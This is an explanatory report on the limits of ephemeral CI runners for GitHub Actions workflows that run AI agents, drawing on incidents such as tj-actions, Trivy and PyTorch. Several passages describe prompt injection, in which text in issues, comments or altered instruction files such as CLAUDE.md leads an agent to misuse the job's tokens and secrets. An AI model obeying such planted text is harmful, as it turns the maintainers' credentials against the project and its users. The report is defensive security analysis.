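# What ephemeral CI environments do and do not protect against when AI agents run in them

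## How runners, workflows and agents work together

Continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) automatically builds, tests and releases software when its code changes. When a developer proposes an edit, a machine in a data centre compiles the program, runs its tests and reports any failures. CI/CD systems are hard to secure because their purpose is to run code that people send them. Mohler describes CI/CD tools as offering "remote code execution as a service" in *Securing GitHub Actions Workflows* (2024), part of GitHub's guidance to its users.

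A runner is the machine that executes a CI job. A common safeguard is to use ephemeral runners, which the platform creates for a single job and destroys when the job ends. The reasoning is that an attacker who gets onto one loses access within minutes. Projects now also run AI agents on these machines. An agent is a program in which a language model reads material, decides on a next step and carries it out with tools. Agents often hold credentials and often read text that strangers wrote, which raises the question of how much protection destroying the machine gives.

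Most of the public evidence concerns GitHub Actions, the CI/CD service built into the code-hosting site GitHub. One reason is its popularity. Nesbitt (2026), in *GitHub Actions Security in Python Packages*, calls it the dominant CI system for open-source Python software. Another reason is that anyone can read and search the automation files of public GitHub projects, so researchers can study thousands of them. Other platforms, such as GitLab, have counterparts to most of what follows, but with different names and defaults, so findings about GitHub may not apply to them.

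### One pull request, from submission to test result

Suppose a volunteer wants to fix a bug in an open-source library but doesn't have permission to change its repository, which stores the project's code and history. The volunteer makes a personal copy (a fork), edits it, and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the edit into the original (base) repository.

Opening the pull request is an event, which in this project triggers a workflow. A workflow is a text file in the repository that defines which jobs run, on which events and with which permissions. On GitHub, a push of new code, a new issue, a schedule or a person pressing a button can also start one. This project's workflow runs the test suite on every pull request.

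Each job in the workflow gets its own runner, and jobs run in parallel by default. A job is a series of steps, and each step either runs a script or calls an action, a reusable package of code that often comes from someone outside the project. The steps in a job share one machine, so a later step can use whatever an earlier one left on the disk. If maintainers test a library on three versions of a language and two operating systems, the workflow runs six jobs on six runners. GitHub provides a new virtual machine for each job, but a project can instead use a self-hosted runner, a machine that the project's owner operates and may or may not erase between jobs.

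Before a job begins, GitHub issues it a job token (GITHUB_TOKEN), a credential the job uses to act on the repository. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, the token covers only the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes. A maintainer can set the token's permissions separately for each job, limiting it to reading code or letting it post comments, change files and publish releases. Some jobs also need credentials for other services, such as a private package registry or a cloud account. The owner stores these on the platform as secrets, and the workflow file names the ones a job needs.

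The job's first step is usually a standard action, checkout, which copies the code onto the runner. The next step installs the libraries that the project depends on. Downloading them every time is slow, so the job first looks for a cache, files that an earlier job saved so that later jobs can skip repeated work. The job then runs the tests. It may also produce an artifact, a file that it stores for later jobs, users or releases, such as a compiled program or a report on how much of the code the tests exercised. The result appears on the pull request's page, and the platform destroys the runner, but caches and artifacts remain in the platform's storage.

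A second workflow sometimes runs next. GitHub (2020) introduced the `workflow_run` event, which starts one workflow when another begins or completes. GitHub's example was a follow-up job that takes the artifacts from a pull request's tests, analyses them and posts a comment. That job has secrets and a token that can write to the repository, which the test job might not have had. The trigger mostly determines which jobs get those credentials and when.

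### Two triggers for the same event

The tests run code from a volunteer who is a stranger to the project. GitHub has two similarly named triggers for this situation, with very different consequences.

With `pull_request`, GitHub runs the project as it would look with the volunteer's change merged in. That includes the workflow file, so the volunteer controls both the code under test and the instructions for testing it. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* lists the limits that make this tolerable. When the pull request comes from a fork, the job gets a read-only token and no other secrets, and GitHub can require a maintainer to approve the run first. These limits don't apply to a pull request from a branch in the base repository, because only someone with write access can create a branch there.

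With `pull_request_target`, the same event starts the job in the base repository's context. GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, and a plain checkout fetches the code from there too. The stranger controls neither, so GitHub trusts the job as much as one started by a maintainer's push. The job can receive a write token and access the secrets of the repository and the organisation that owns it.

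Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, write that GitHub built the trigger for chores such as labelling pull requests, where the job never uses the contributor's code. GitHub's guide also includes jobs that need both the contributor's code and the project's credentials, such as a coverage report that depends on a private registry. These jobs become dangerous when the maintainer overrides the default so that the job fetches the contributor's version, and a later step builds or tests it. Fetching the code does not execute it, but building or testing it can run a stranger's program with access to the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub names it as the root cause of several supply-chain compromises, meaning attacks that reach users through software they already trust. Fiedler and Larson,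 who work on security for the Python Software Foundation, do not blame carelessness, because the unsafe version of a workflow file is "one line away from the safe one".

GitHub has tightened the `pull_request_target` trigger in stages. Until late 2025, a pull request could run an outdated workflow from an old branch, even after the maintainers had fixed the copy on the default branch. The change in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) prevents this by always using the default branch. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of the checkout action that refuses to fetch a fork's code in these jobs unless the maintainer opts out. GitHub (2026) reported in July that older versions had received the same check, but workflows that pin one exact older release still have to be upgraded by hand. The largest change, blocking the trigger in all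 public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it, was scheduled for only recently. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set the date for December 2, a month later than first planned. Private repositories keep the old behaviour. Incidents from before mid-2026 therefore happened under looser defaults than public projects have today, which affects how much they reveal about current risk.

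The December rule covers only one trigger. A workflow can also start when someone opens an issue or comments on one (`issues` and `issue_comment`), and almost anyone with an account can do this on a public repository. Those jobs run with the repository's token and can reach its secrets, as Fiedler and Larson point out for comments. Before agents, a typical use was a bot that ran the tests when someone typed a set phrase. Agents also get much of their work from issues and comments.

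### An agent in the same job

Adding an agent to a workflow takes one step, which calls an action that installs the agent and passes it a prompt. The workflow file, trigger and runner otherwise stay the same. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) call the result an agentic workflow in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They list the usual tasks as issue triage, pull-request review, code changes, test debugging and help with releases.

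OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the manual for running its Codex coding agent in CI, uses code review as its example. A new or updated pull request starts a job, which checks out the merged code and runs the agent with a prompt that the maintainers keep in the repository. The job's token can read the code and write to pull requests, and the model's API key is stored as a secret. The agent reviews the change, and a second job posts the review as a comment.

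Issue triage works in much the same way. Wang and colleagues describe a workflow from Codex's own repository. When someone opens an issue, the first job gives its title and body to the agent with a request to choose labels, and the second job applies the labels the agent returns. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* covers a more open-ended arrangement, in which a person mentions @claude in a comment and the agent analyses the code, makes the change and pushes commits. The agent can also run without a mention, on any GitHub event the maintainer picks.

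The agent reads a prompt written by the maintainers. It may also read repository files, issue and pull request text, comments, logs and the output of earlier steps, and on a public project much of this other material comes from outside the project. The agent's tools depend on the configuration. Wang and colleagues found agents that edit files, run shell commands, call GitHub's API, post comments and apply labels.

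The agent uses those tools with the job's permissions, not those of the person who wrote the issue. An agent whose token can change files in the repository will therefore read text from people who cannot change those files themselves. OpenAI warns that Codex has "broad access" on GitHub's runners unless the maintainer restricts it. By default, OpenAI's action allows only people with write access to start it, and it removes administrator rights on the machine before the agent runs. A sandbox setting can further limit the agent's file and network access.

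Unlike ordinary tests, an agent needs the model key to run, and a `pull_request` job from a fork receives no secrets. If the key is a stored secret, a project cannot use the safer `pull_request` trigger to review strangers' contributions automatically. It has to use a trigger that provides secrets or have a maintainer start the agent by hand. Triaging strangers' issues also requires relaxing the rule about who can start the agent, and the Codex labelling workflow lets any user start it.

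Few AI-assisted actions have an explicit setting for who may invoke them. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions identified as AI-assisted, mostly in GitHub's marketplace, and found such a setting in only 21. They classed 160 of the 1,033 as agentic, meaning able to act as well as return text. They worked from the files that describe each action's inputs and outputs, so they could have missed checks in an action's code.

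Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. For example, an agent may be sorting issues when a sentence in one of them changes what it sets out to do. An instruction file is a file in the repository that an agent loads as guidance from its operator. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, Codex loads AGENTS.md, and Google's Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md. Maintainers use these files to record coding standards and project rules, and Anthropic advertises that its action respects them. A pull request can propose changes to an instruction file as it can to any other file in the repository.

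Thousands of projects use these arrangements. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files naming the Claude Code Action, 2,200 naming the Codex Action and 1,600 naming the Gemini CLI Action. These counts include workflows that nobody runs any more and miss private repositories and agents that a script starts directly. Wang and colleagues searched for a longer list of actions and collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. The two totals differ, probably because the searches used different dates and methods.

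### Four premises

Mohler warns against attaching permanent self-hosted machines to public repositories, because a stranger's pull request could leave a malicious program running there or open a way into the owner's network. Mohler adds that the warning does not apply to GitHub's own runners, since each is "always a clean isolated virtual machine" that GitHub destroys after the job. People who rely on ephemeral runners often extend this point about machines to the view that an attack on a job ends when the job ends, which depends on four premises.

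1. Whatever an intruder gains stays on the machine. Passwords, tokens and private code that the job could read do not leave the runner, or are worthless anywhere else.

2. The machine is really gone afterwards. The platform erases its disk and memory and stops every process, and no later job lands on the same installation.

3. The next job starts from clean inputs. Its code, workflow file, cache and artifacts are the ones that the maintainers intended, whatever happened in the job before.

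4. While it runs, the job does only what its workflow file says. Someone who has read the file knows what the job will do with its token, its secrets and its network connection.

If all four conditions hold, the harm ends when the job does. The first two dispose of what the intruder took and the environment the intruder was in. The third protects later jobs. The fourth covers the minutes when the job is running and can still use the permissions the maintainers gave it to act on the repository and the outside world.

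## What erasing the machine after each job prevents

Ephemeral runners are meant to make premise 2 true: when the job ends, the machine is gone and no later job runs on it. The premise is reliable on GitHub's own runners. On self-hosted runners it depends on the owner doing the necessary work, and several of the best-known CI compromises began on machines whose owners had not done it.

### What disappears with the machine

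An intruder who gets onto an ordinary server usually tries to stay there, by leaving a program running in the background or by replacing a common tool, such as a compiler, with an altered copy. On an ephemeral runner, these tricks work only until the job ends. The next job starts with a fresh compiler and no leftover processes. The attacker has to get in again, and by then the maintainers may have closed the way in. Erasing the machine also deletes private source code, temporary files and passwords that legitimate jobs left on the disk.

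Erasing the machine also undoes an agent's own mistakes. An agent that can run shell commands may delete the wrong directory, install the wrong version of a library or overwrite a configuration file. On a developer's laptop, this can destroy work that exists nowhere else. On an ephemeral runner, the agent works on a copy of the repository, so a mistake usually means only a failed job and a second attempt. For most projects, this probably matters more often than the protection against intruders. However, erasure only undoes changes that stay on the machine, so it doesn't restore a branch that an agent deletes from the real repository through GitHub's API.

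According to GitHub's bug bounty rules, the virtual machines behind its hosted runners are "not persisted / re-used", and each sits on its own virtual network, where it should not be able to see other users' running jobs. GitHub deliberately gives jobs root access, or full administrative control, so that they can install whatever software they need. This would be reckless on a shared server but is reasonable here because nobody will use the machine again.

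In the same rules, GitHub treats a job as "a single trust domain", because code in any step can already read the job's token, secrets and files and can influence every later step. The protection therefore starts at the job's boundary, and GitHub pays nothing for a report that one step can attack another in the same job. To be paid, a researcher has to show a way across that boundary, for example into another repository, another job's secrets or another customer's runner.

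Erasing the machine after each job separates one job from the next, but it does not separate the steps within a job. This matters when an agent shares a job with other work. Suppose an agent installs a faulty testing library, and the next step uses it to run tests that wrongly pass. The platform erases the library when the job ends, but the false pass stays on the pull request's page, where a maintainer may rely on it.

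### Runners that stay up between jobs

Projects run their own machines, called self-hosted runners, when they need hardware or an operating system that GitHub doesn't offer. These runners have also been free to use with GitHub Actions, according to the security company Sysdig. Unless the owner arranges otherwise, successive jobs run on the same installation. LinuxSecurity says such a machine may retain credentials, temporary artifacts, shell histories and environment variables long after a workflow finishes. Mohler and the *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advise against using self-hosted runners with public repositories.

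In 2026 someone put malware into the GitHub action for Trivy, a popular security scanner. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* describes how the malware targeted the job's own secrets on GitHub's hosted Linux runners, but searched the file system broadly for credentials on self-hosted ones. Erasing the hosted runners after each job didn't protect the secrets of the job in progress, but it left nothing from earlier jobs for the malware to search. Sysdig uses another campaign, Shai-Hulud, to show how attackers can use self-hosted runners to keep their access to a machine.

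The most thoroughly documented compromise of persistent runners is older and involved PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework that began at Meta. Security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan got onto its self-hosted runners and reported the problem to Meta in August 2023. Stawinski published his account in January 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain*, the researchers obtained several sets of Amazon cloud keys and GitHub access tokens, which would have let them upload malicious PyTorch releases. The tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories in the PyTorch organisation, with administrative control over several.

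PyTorch required a maintainer's approval only for first-time contributors, but fixing a typo was enough to lose that status (Willison, 2024). The project also wrongly assumed that its runners were safe to reuse after running a stranger's code. Two months after the report, Meta told the researchers that it considered the issue mitigated. The recommended fixes were to require approval for every outside contributor and to use isolated, ephemeral runners.

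Ephemeral runners would probably have stopped this attack early. The machine running the fork's job would have held little worth stealing, only a read-only token and no other secrets, and would have been erased after that one job. PyTorch's runners stayed up, so the researchers could keep their access and use it to reach more valuable credentials.

Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside the browser, had a similar problem in March 2025. Its tests ran on Jenkins, a separate CI system, so the details of GitHub's runners don't apply. A contributor could change the code after a maintainer had approved it but before it reached the test machines. Stawinski ran code on more than a dozen machines and then stopped. *Agent of Chaos*, Stawinski's account for the security firm Praetorian, notes that some of them appeared to run several jobs without shutting down, which might have let an attacker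 steal credentials from other builds.

Node.js (2025) reports 24 compromised machines. The project took them out of service, restricted new test runs from 21 March to 1 April, and was still rebuilding machines on 2 April. It also audited 140 Jenkins jobs and changed the approval check so that it covers one exact version of the code. The Node.js software itself was unaffected.

Persistence explains only part of the delay, since the project would have had to find and fix the vulnerable jobs on any kind of machine. But an ephemeral system rebuilds the machine after every job, whether or not anyone suspects an intruder. Node.js had practical reasons for its setup: it tests on about 100 runners with several operating systems and processor types, and a volunteer project can't easily replace them all with disposable virtual machines.

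### When a runner is really ephemeral

GitHub erases its hosted runners itself, but "ephemeral" means something narrower for self-hosted runners. If an owner registers a runner with the ephemeral option, GitHub guarantees that it will assign the runner only one job and then deregister it, which removes it from the pool of available runners. GitHub leaves erasing the disk to the owner, who can create their own "automation that wipes the runner", according to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*.

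If the owner never sets up the wiping, the runner leaves GitHub's pool but the computer stays on. A program the job started can keep running and using the network. If the owner's scripts later register the same computer again, GitHub counts it as a new runner, and the next job starts with whatever the last one left behind. Premise 2 is then false, even though every runner in GitHub's list is set as ephemeral. For owners who use Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, GitHub offers a tool that manages a runner's whole life cycle, including cleanup. Owners who use GitHub's more general toolkit have to create and destroy the machines themselves.

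Containers are a common way to give each job a clean start, and OWASP names them as an example of ephemeral runners. A container is a group of processes with its own set of files, but it shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the host. Deleting it removes an agent's bad install as thoroughly as deleting a virtual machine would, but the host keeps running and any folders its containers share remain. GitHub warns in *Secure use* that one job can compromise another by writing to a directory that a later job processes. An attacker who finds a flaw in the shared core may also be able to escape the container. A fresh container on a reused host satisfies premise 2 only if jobs share no writable storage and cannot escape to the host.

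Some jobs can get out of their container without exploiting a flaw. A job that builds container images has to communicate with Docker, the program that manages containers, and owners sometimes allow this by giving the job access to the host's own copy of Docker. GitHub warns that a job with this access can inspect other running containers and execute commands inside them. In practice the job controls the host, so an intruder can start a process there that keeps running after the platform deletes the job's container. To be sure of removing everything the job started, the owner has to destroy the whole host after each job.

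Cloud credentials on the host can undo the benefit of wiping the machine, even when the wiping is perfect. Companies often assign an identity to a cloud machine, and the cloud provider supplies credentials to programs running on it. Each replacement machine receives the same identity, so every job can use its permissions, including a job in which an agent reads a stranger's text. Premise 2 is true here, but premise 1 fails because the credentials can work elsewhere after they leave the machine. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign whose operators added a buggy job in October 2026 to collect cloud credentials and host files from self-hosted runners. OWASP recommends keeping sensitive data off runner machines and limiting which internal systems they can reach.

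Even a complete wipe only returns the machine to its base image, the template from which the platform creates each new runner. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) reports a misconfiguration that gave access to GitHub's internal infrastructure. Khan judged it very likely that an attacker could have used this access to put malicious code into all the base images for GitHub's hosted runners. Every new hosted runner would then have started out compromised, including those that replaced erased machines.

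According to SecurityWeek, Khan got in through the repository for GitHub's runner images, using the same class of attack on self-hosted runners that later worked on PyTorch. The weak point was a runner in the process that supplied GitHub's hosted virtual machines, so Khan did not have to break the separation between those machines. Their safety depended partly on a runner that GitHub had not set up to be disposable.

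### The evidence goes too

Erasing the machine removes an intruder's traces along with the intruder. An investigator looking into a break-in wants to see which files the attacker changed, which programs were running and what was in memory. On a persistent server the investigator can copy the disk, although a skilled attacker may have tampered with it. An ephemeral runner is usually erased hours or days before anyone becomes suspicious.

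Agents make the loss worse because they choose their commands during the job. For a fixed script, the workflow file at least shows which commands the maintainers intended. For an agent, it shows only the task and the permissions. Running the job again may not help, because the agent can choose different commands the second time.

The main record that survives on GitHub is the run log, which contains the text the job's steps printed. In a post about attackers who used GitHub Actions to attack web-hosting servers, Robert urges owners to keep these logs because they are "your only trace". But a program that prints nothing may leave little in them, and an agent's log is only as detailed as its settings allow.

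The logs also expire. The newsletter Main Branch reported that from 1 October 2026, GitHub's retention setting for logs and artifacts would also apply to workflow run history. Public repositories can keep these records for at most 90 days, and raising the limit later doesn't restore what GitHub has already deleted. A project that discovers a compromise four months after a job ran may be unable to show that the job happened, unless it saved the records elsewhere.

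On self-hosted runners, the runner software also writes logs on the machine itself. These logs are lost when the machine is erased, so GitHub recommends sending them to outside storage before putting ephemeral runners into production. Other evidence can be preserved the same way, but the job has to send it out while running, to a place where the job cannot later alter it.

GitHub acknowledged the problem in its March 2026 security roadmap for Actions, writing that runners "shouldn't be treated as disposable black boxes". It said that after an incident, organisations often have limited insight into what ran, where data went and how the compromise unfolded. Its planned remedy is the Actions Data Stream, which would send records of CI activity to a customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud in near real time. The records would cover workflow and job runs, the actions they used and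 the dependencies they loaded.

GitHub aimed for a public preview in three to six months and general availability in six to nine, which meant by September 2026 and by the end of that December. As of early December, GitHub does not appear to have announced either, so projects can't count on having it.

The first version would still leave much of an agent's work unrecorded. GitHub plans to add network activity later, and lists monitoring of individual processes and files as a future goal with no date. An investigator could learn that an agent's job ran and which action started it, but not which files the agent opened. Records from the agent itself can fill part of that gap. GitHub has begun a public preview that gives some enterprise customers session data from its Copilot agents, including those in the cloud, according to AInauten's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*.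 Projects that use other agents have to arrange their own record before the runner disappears.

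## Stolen credentials that stay valid after the job

Erasing a runner deletes its copy of every credential the job used, but not copies that an intruder has already sent elsewhere. Most credentials are short strings, and the service that accepts one, such as a cloud provider or a package registry, usually checks the string and not the machine it came from. Premise 1 is that an intruder's gains stay on the machine and are worthless elsewhere. Getting a few dozen characters out of the job is enough to make the first part false. Whether the second part holds depends on how soon the stolen credential stops working.

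The exposure window is the time from the theft until the credential expires or someone revokes it, whichever comes first.

### Three credentials in a ten-minute job

Suppose a job runs on an ephemeral runner from 12:00 to 12:10. It holds three credentials. The first is the job token. The second is a temporary session with a cloud provider, which the job opened at 12:02 by presenting an identity token, a signed statement from GitHub that identifies the job. The owner of the cloud account has set a one-hour limit on these sessions. The third is a token for publishing to a package registry, which the maintainer created two years ago with no expiry date. At 12:04 a malicious library copies all three to a machine elsewhere. The maintainer learns of the theft 30 days later and revokes the registry token.

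| Credential | What ends it | Exposure window | Time left once the runner is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job token | The end of the job, at 12:10 | 6 minutes | None |
| Cloud session | Expiry, at 13:02 | 58 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Registry token | Revocation, after 30 days | 30 days | Almost all of it |

Every figure in the table would be the same on a persistent machine that nobody erased. The job token stops working at 12:10 because GitHub expires it when the job ends, which is also when the platform destroys the runner. If the job had ended at 12:05, the job token's window would have shrunk to one minute and the other two windows would not have changed.

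A job that hangs or runs for a long time keeps its token valid. According to GitHub, the token can last up to six hours on a hosted runner, the longest a job may run there. Jobs on self-hosted runners can run for five days, but GitHub refreshes their tokens for only 24 hours. Maintainers can set a lower time limit for jobs in the workflow file, which also reduces how long a token can stay valid.

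In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. They uploaded two of them with a registry token that nobody had revoked (Houwing, 2026, *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*).

Jobs that run agents tend to hold at least one long-lived credential, the key for the agent's model. A thief can use that key until the owner notices, unless it expires first.

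### tj-actions: a token stolen three months earlier

In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that lists the files a pull request changes. More than 23,000 repositories used it. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the attack back through a series of stolen personal access tokens. A personal access token lets a program act as a GitHub user in every repository the token covers.

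The series began with SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java code. On 28 November 2024, a maintainer who was having trouble with a CI job added their personal access token to the workflow. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger and ran code from pull requests. Eight days later, an attacker opened a pull request and stole the token. It still worked when the attacker first used it 95 days after that.

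On 11 March 2025 the attacker used the token to give a new account write access to SpotBugs's main repository. The secrets there included the personal token of another maintainer, who also worked on reviewdog, a collection of code-review actions. The attacker used that token to alter a reviewdog action, and the altered version stayed in place for just under two hours. The CI of tj-actions ran it, which leaked the personal token of the project's bot account. On 14 March the attacker used the bot's token to point every version tag of the project's changed-files action to malicious code.

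The SpotBugs maintainer replaced all their tokens on about 21 March, after a warning from GitHub. The token that started the attack was therefore exposed for about 105 days. A job token in its place would have limited the attacker to one repository for the length of one job. The personal tokens gave access to other repositories, so a mistake in a Java tool ended up affecting thousands of unrelated projects.

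The altered tj-actions/changed-files action printed each job's credentials in the workflow's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* reports that StepSecurity, which discovered the attack, found no evidence that the credentials were sent anywhere else. The log remains after the runner is deleted, so a thief could take the credentials without access to the machine.

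The security company Endor Labs counted 218 repositories that leaked secrets, according to SC Media UK. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed credentials, found 1,104 workflow runs during the attack and signs of exploitation in 276 of them. Some early reports, including one in SC Media, said more than 23,000 repositories leaked secrets, but that is the number that used the action, and most of them did not run the malicious version.

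GitGuardian counted 603 exposed secrets, of which 466 (77%) were job tokens that would no longer have worked an hour later. GitGuardian thinks the attacker probably couldn't collect the secrets fast enough to use the short-lived ones, because they were printed in logs. Expiry was therefore probably the main protection for the job tokens. The other secrets included AWS keys, Docker Hub credentials and personal access tokens, which their owners had to revoke.

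Most owners seem to have done so. When GitGuardian tested the leaked secrets, it could confirm that only 1% still worked, which it credits to the owners' quick response. The job tokens lower this figure, though, because they would have expired anyway. One per cent of 603 is about six secrets, or roughly 4% of the 137 that were not job tokens. That is still a good result, although some secrets that GitGuardian could not confirm as valid may also have worked.

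The tj-actions maintainer revoked the stolen token and decided to stop using personal access tokens in the organisation's projects, according to SC Media. In *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged affected owners to replace exposed secrets immediately.

### Why log masking didn't stop the leak

GitHub tries to keep secrets out of logs by comparing a running job's output with the secrets it gave the job and hiding any exact match. This works well for accidents, such as a script that prints all its settings while someone is debugging it. An agent can easily make the same mistake when it investigates a failed test.

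Masking doesn't stop code that deliberately leaks a secret, because the code can read the value and change its form before printing it, so the output no longer matches the secret. The tj-actions malware got credentials past masking this way. GitHub warns that masking is "not a true security boundary", and Houwing notes that GitHub's security researchers had explained the weakness in 2021.

An agent could also get past log masking without bad intent. It might convert a configuration file to another format and print the result, with the secret slightly changed. It might also quote the secret in a pull request comment, where log masking doesn't apply.

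GitHub added a second check in November 2026, now in public preview (GitHub, 2026). When a workflow run finishes, GitHub scans the log for strings that look like known types of credentials and alerts the repository's owner if it finds any. The alert comes too late to prevent a leak, and the job token has expired by then, but it could help the owner revoke a long-lived key within hours instead of weeks. Because the scan looks for recognisable patterns, it would probably miss a secret that someone had deliberately disguised.

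### Trivy: credentials replaced too slowly

The March 2026 attack on the Trivy security scanner shows that revocation can fail even when the owner knows about the theft. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's GitHub Actions setup in late February and took a privileged access token. On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the incident and rotated its credentials, which means issuing new ones and revoking the old.

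The Trivy team took a few days to rotate its credentials and did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), concludes that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets as the team created them. Revoking all the old credentials first would have prevented this, but Trivy's automation would have stopped until the new ones were in place.

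On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of its GitHub action to malware. The malicious version stayed available for about three hours and the altered action for about twelve. The project had built the malicious version on an ephemeral runner, but this didn't help because the attackers relied on stolen credentials and didn't need continued access to any machine.

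They returned on 22 March, uploaded malicious Trivy images to Docker Hub and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua then locked down the tokens and service accounts across its open-source organisation, tightened permissions and began to move away from long-lived tokens.

The European Commission was one victim. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, assesses with high confidence that attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's AWS accounts through Trivy on 19 March. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March and secured the key the next day, about six days after the attackers obtained it. In that time the attackers copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and the content of some emails. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service.

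The attackers had also used the stolen key to create another access key for an existing user. If the Commission had revoked only the original key, the attackers could have kept their access through the new one. When a credential can create others, the danger can therefore last longer than the credential's own exposure window.

Other tokens from the Trivy compromise seem to have lasted far longer. The cloud-security company Wiz has been tracking the Gheist campaign since 15 September 2026. McCarthy and Ramati, who work for Wiz, traced some of the campaign's GitHub access to tokens exposed in earlier attacks such as Trivy, and some to logs from malware that steals passwords from personal computers. They don't report how much came from each source. If the campaign used the original Trivy tokens from March, these had stayed valid for about six months. Other attackers may instead have used the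 March tokens to steal newer ones.

### Identity tokens instead of stored keys

A project can avoid storing a cloud key by using OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. The owner of the cloud account first tells the provider which repositories, branches or workflows to trust. When a job needs access, GitHub issues it an identity token that names its repository and workflow. The job sends the token to the cloud provider, which checks GitHub's signature, compares the token's details with the owner's rules and returns temporary credentials.

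This removes the permanent cloud key from the repository, but the session credentials are still secrets for as long as they work, and in the ten-minute job they outlived the runner by 52 minutes. Mohler, who recommends this approach, therefore overstates its benefit in arguing that, without long-lived credentials, there is no longer a risk that a compromised account will take secrets from the CI environment. The improvement is still large. With one-hour sessions, the attackers would have had an hour in the Commission's AWS account instead of six days, provided that the session's permissions did not let them create a new key.

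The protection also depends on the rules in the cloud account. If the owner trusts a whole repository, any workflow on any branch can open a session. McCarthy and Ramati found that in some organisations hit by Gheist, the victims' own workflows ran on branches the attackers had created and obtained access to AWS. Limiting access to the main branch would probably have blocked them.

A job still needs a stored key for any service that doesn't accept identity tokens. An agent's job may therefore have an ephemeral runner, an expiring job token and a temporary cloud session, but still hold a model API key that works for months after it leaks.

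### Misuse while the job is still running

A short lifetime doesn't prevent misuse before the token expires. GitHub warns that an attacker can automate the theft of a job token and use it within fractions of a second, so six minutes is plenty of time. If the attacker uses the token to change a file in the repository, the change remains after the token expires.

An attacker who can get an agent to follow a prompt injection doesn't need to steal a token. The agent already has the job's permissions and acts inside the job while every credential is valid, so the attack works without any credential leaving the machine.

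Expiry is still useful because many attackers don't use stolen credentials right away. An expired token is useless to someone who reads a public log the next day, or who saves the token for three months until a suitable target appears. Expiry also makes stolen credentials harder to pass on. McCarthy and Ramati saw several unrelated groups using the same compromised GitHub accounts, which would be difficult with tokens that last ten minutes.

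There is less evidence about attackers who are ready to act immediately. Before the wider tj-actions attack, the same attackers targeted one of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase's repositories and obtained a token with write access to it. Coinbase removed the vulnerable workflow 87 minutes later and told Unit 42 that the attack had done no damage. Unit 42 does not establish whether the token had expired, the attackers were too slow, or something else stopped them.

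Narrower permissions limit what anyone can do with a credential before it expires. A job that only labels issues doesn't need a token that can change code. But for years, GitHub's default job token could read and write almost everything in the repository. GitHub made the default read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories, as Houwing points out. Owners of older ones had to opt in, so an older project that has never changed its settings may still give every job a token with broad write access.

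Restricting the job token does not restrict the job's other secrets. A job whose token has no permissions can still receive a cloud key or a personal access token with broad permissions. GitHub therefore advises projects to use the job token whenever possible. If a job needs access to another repository, GitHub prefers a key that covers only that repository, and it tells projects never to use the older "classic" personal access tokens, which cover every repository their owner can access.

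### Scoped secrets

GitHub also plans to control more tightly which jobs receive a secret. Owners now typically make a secret available to a whole repository or organisation. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub proposed scoped secrets, which owners could tie to a particular branch, environment or workflow. A workflow modified or added without approval would not receive them. GitHub also plans to stop letting everyone with write access to a repository manage its secrets.

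Scoping secrets to approved workflows might have stopped the tj-actions attack at SpotBugs, where the attacker took the repository's secrets by adding a new workflow on a new branch. It would have done little to protect the projects that used tj-actions or Trivy's action. The malicious code was inside an action that those projects' unchanged workflow files already called, so GitHub would have treated the workflow as approved and given it the secret. Scoping also doesn't shorten the time a stolen key can be used, since a long-lived key remains long-lived after the right job receives it.

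GitHub aimed to release a preview of scoped secrets within three to six months and the finished feature at six months, in September 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced either, so projects can't yet rely on scoped secrets.

On 28 October GitHub (2026) made lockfiles for workflows generally available, another item on the roadmap with the same target dates. A lockfile records the exact version of every action that a workflow uses, including actions that other actions call. If an attacker redirects a version label, as happened with tj-actions and Trivy, a workflow with a lockfile keeps running the recorded version. The altered code therefore never receives the workflow's secrets, unless the maintainers update the lockfile while the malicious version is in place.

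## Caches, artifacts and releases passed on from one job to the next

Premise 3 is that the next job starts from clean inputs. Lockfiles protect one input, the actions that a workflow calls, but jobs also use files that earlier jobs saved in GitHub's storage. These files remain after the runner is destroyed, so an attacker who alters one can reach a runner that didn't exist at the time of the attack.

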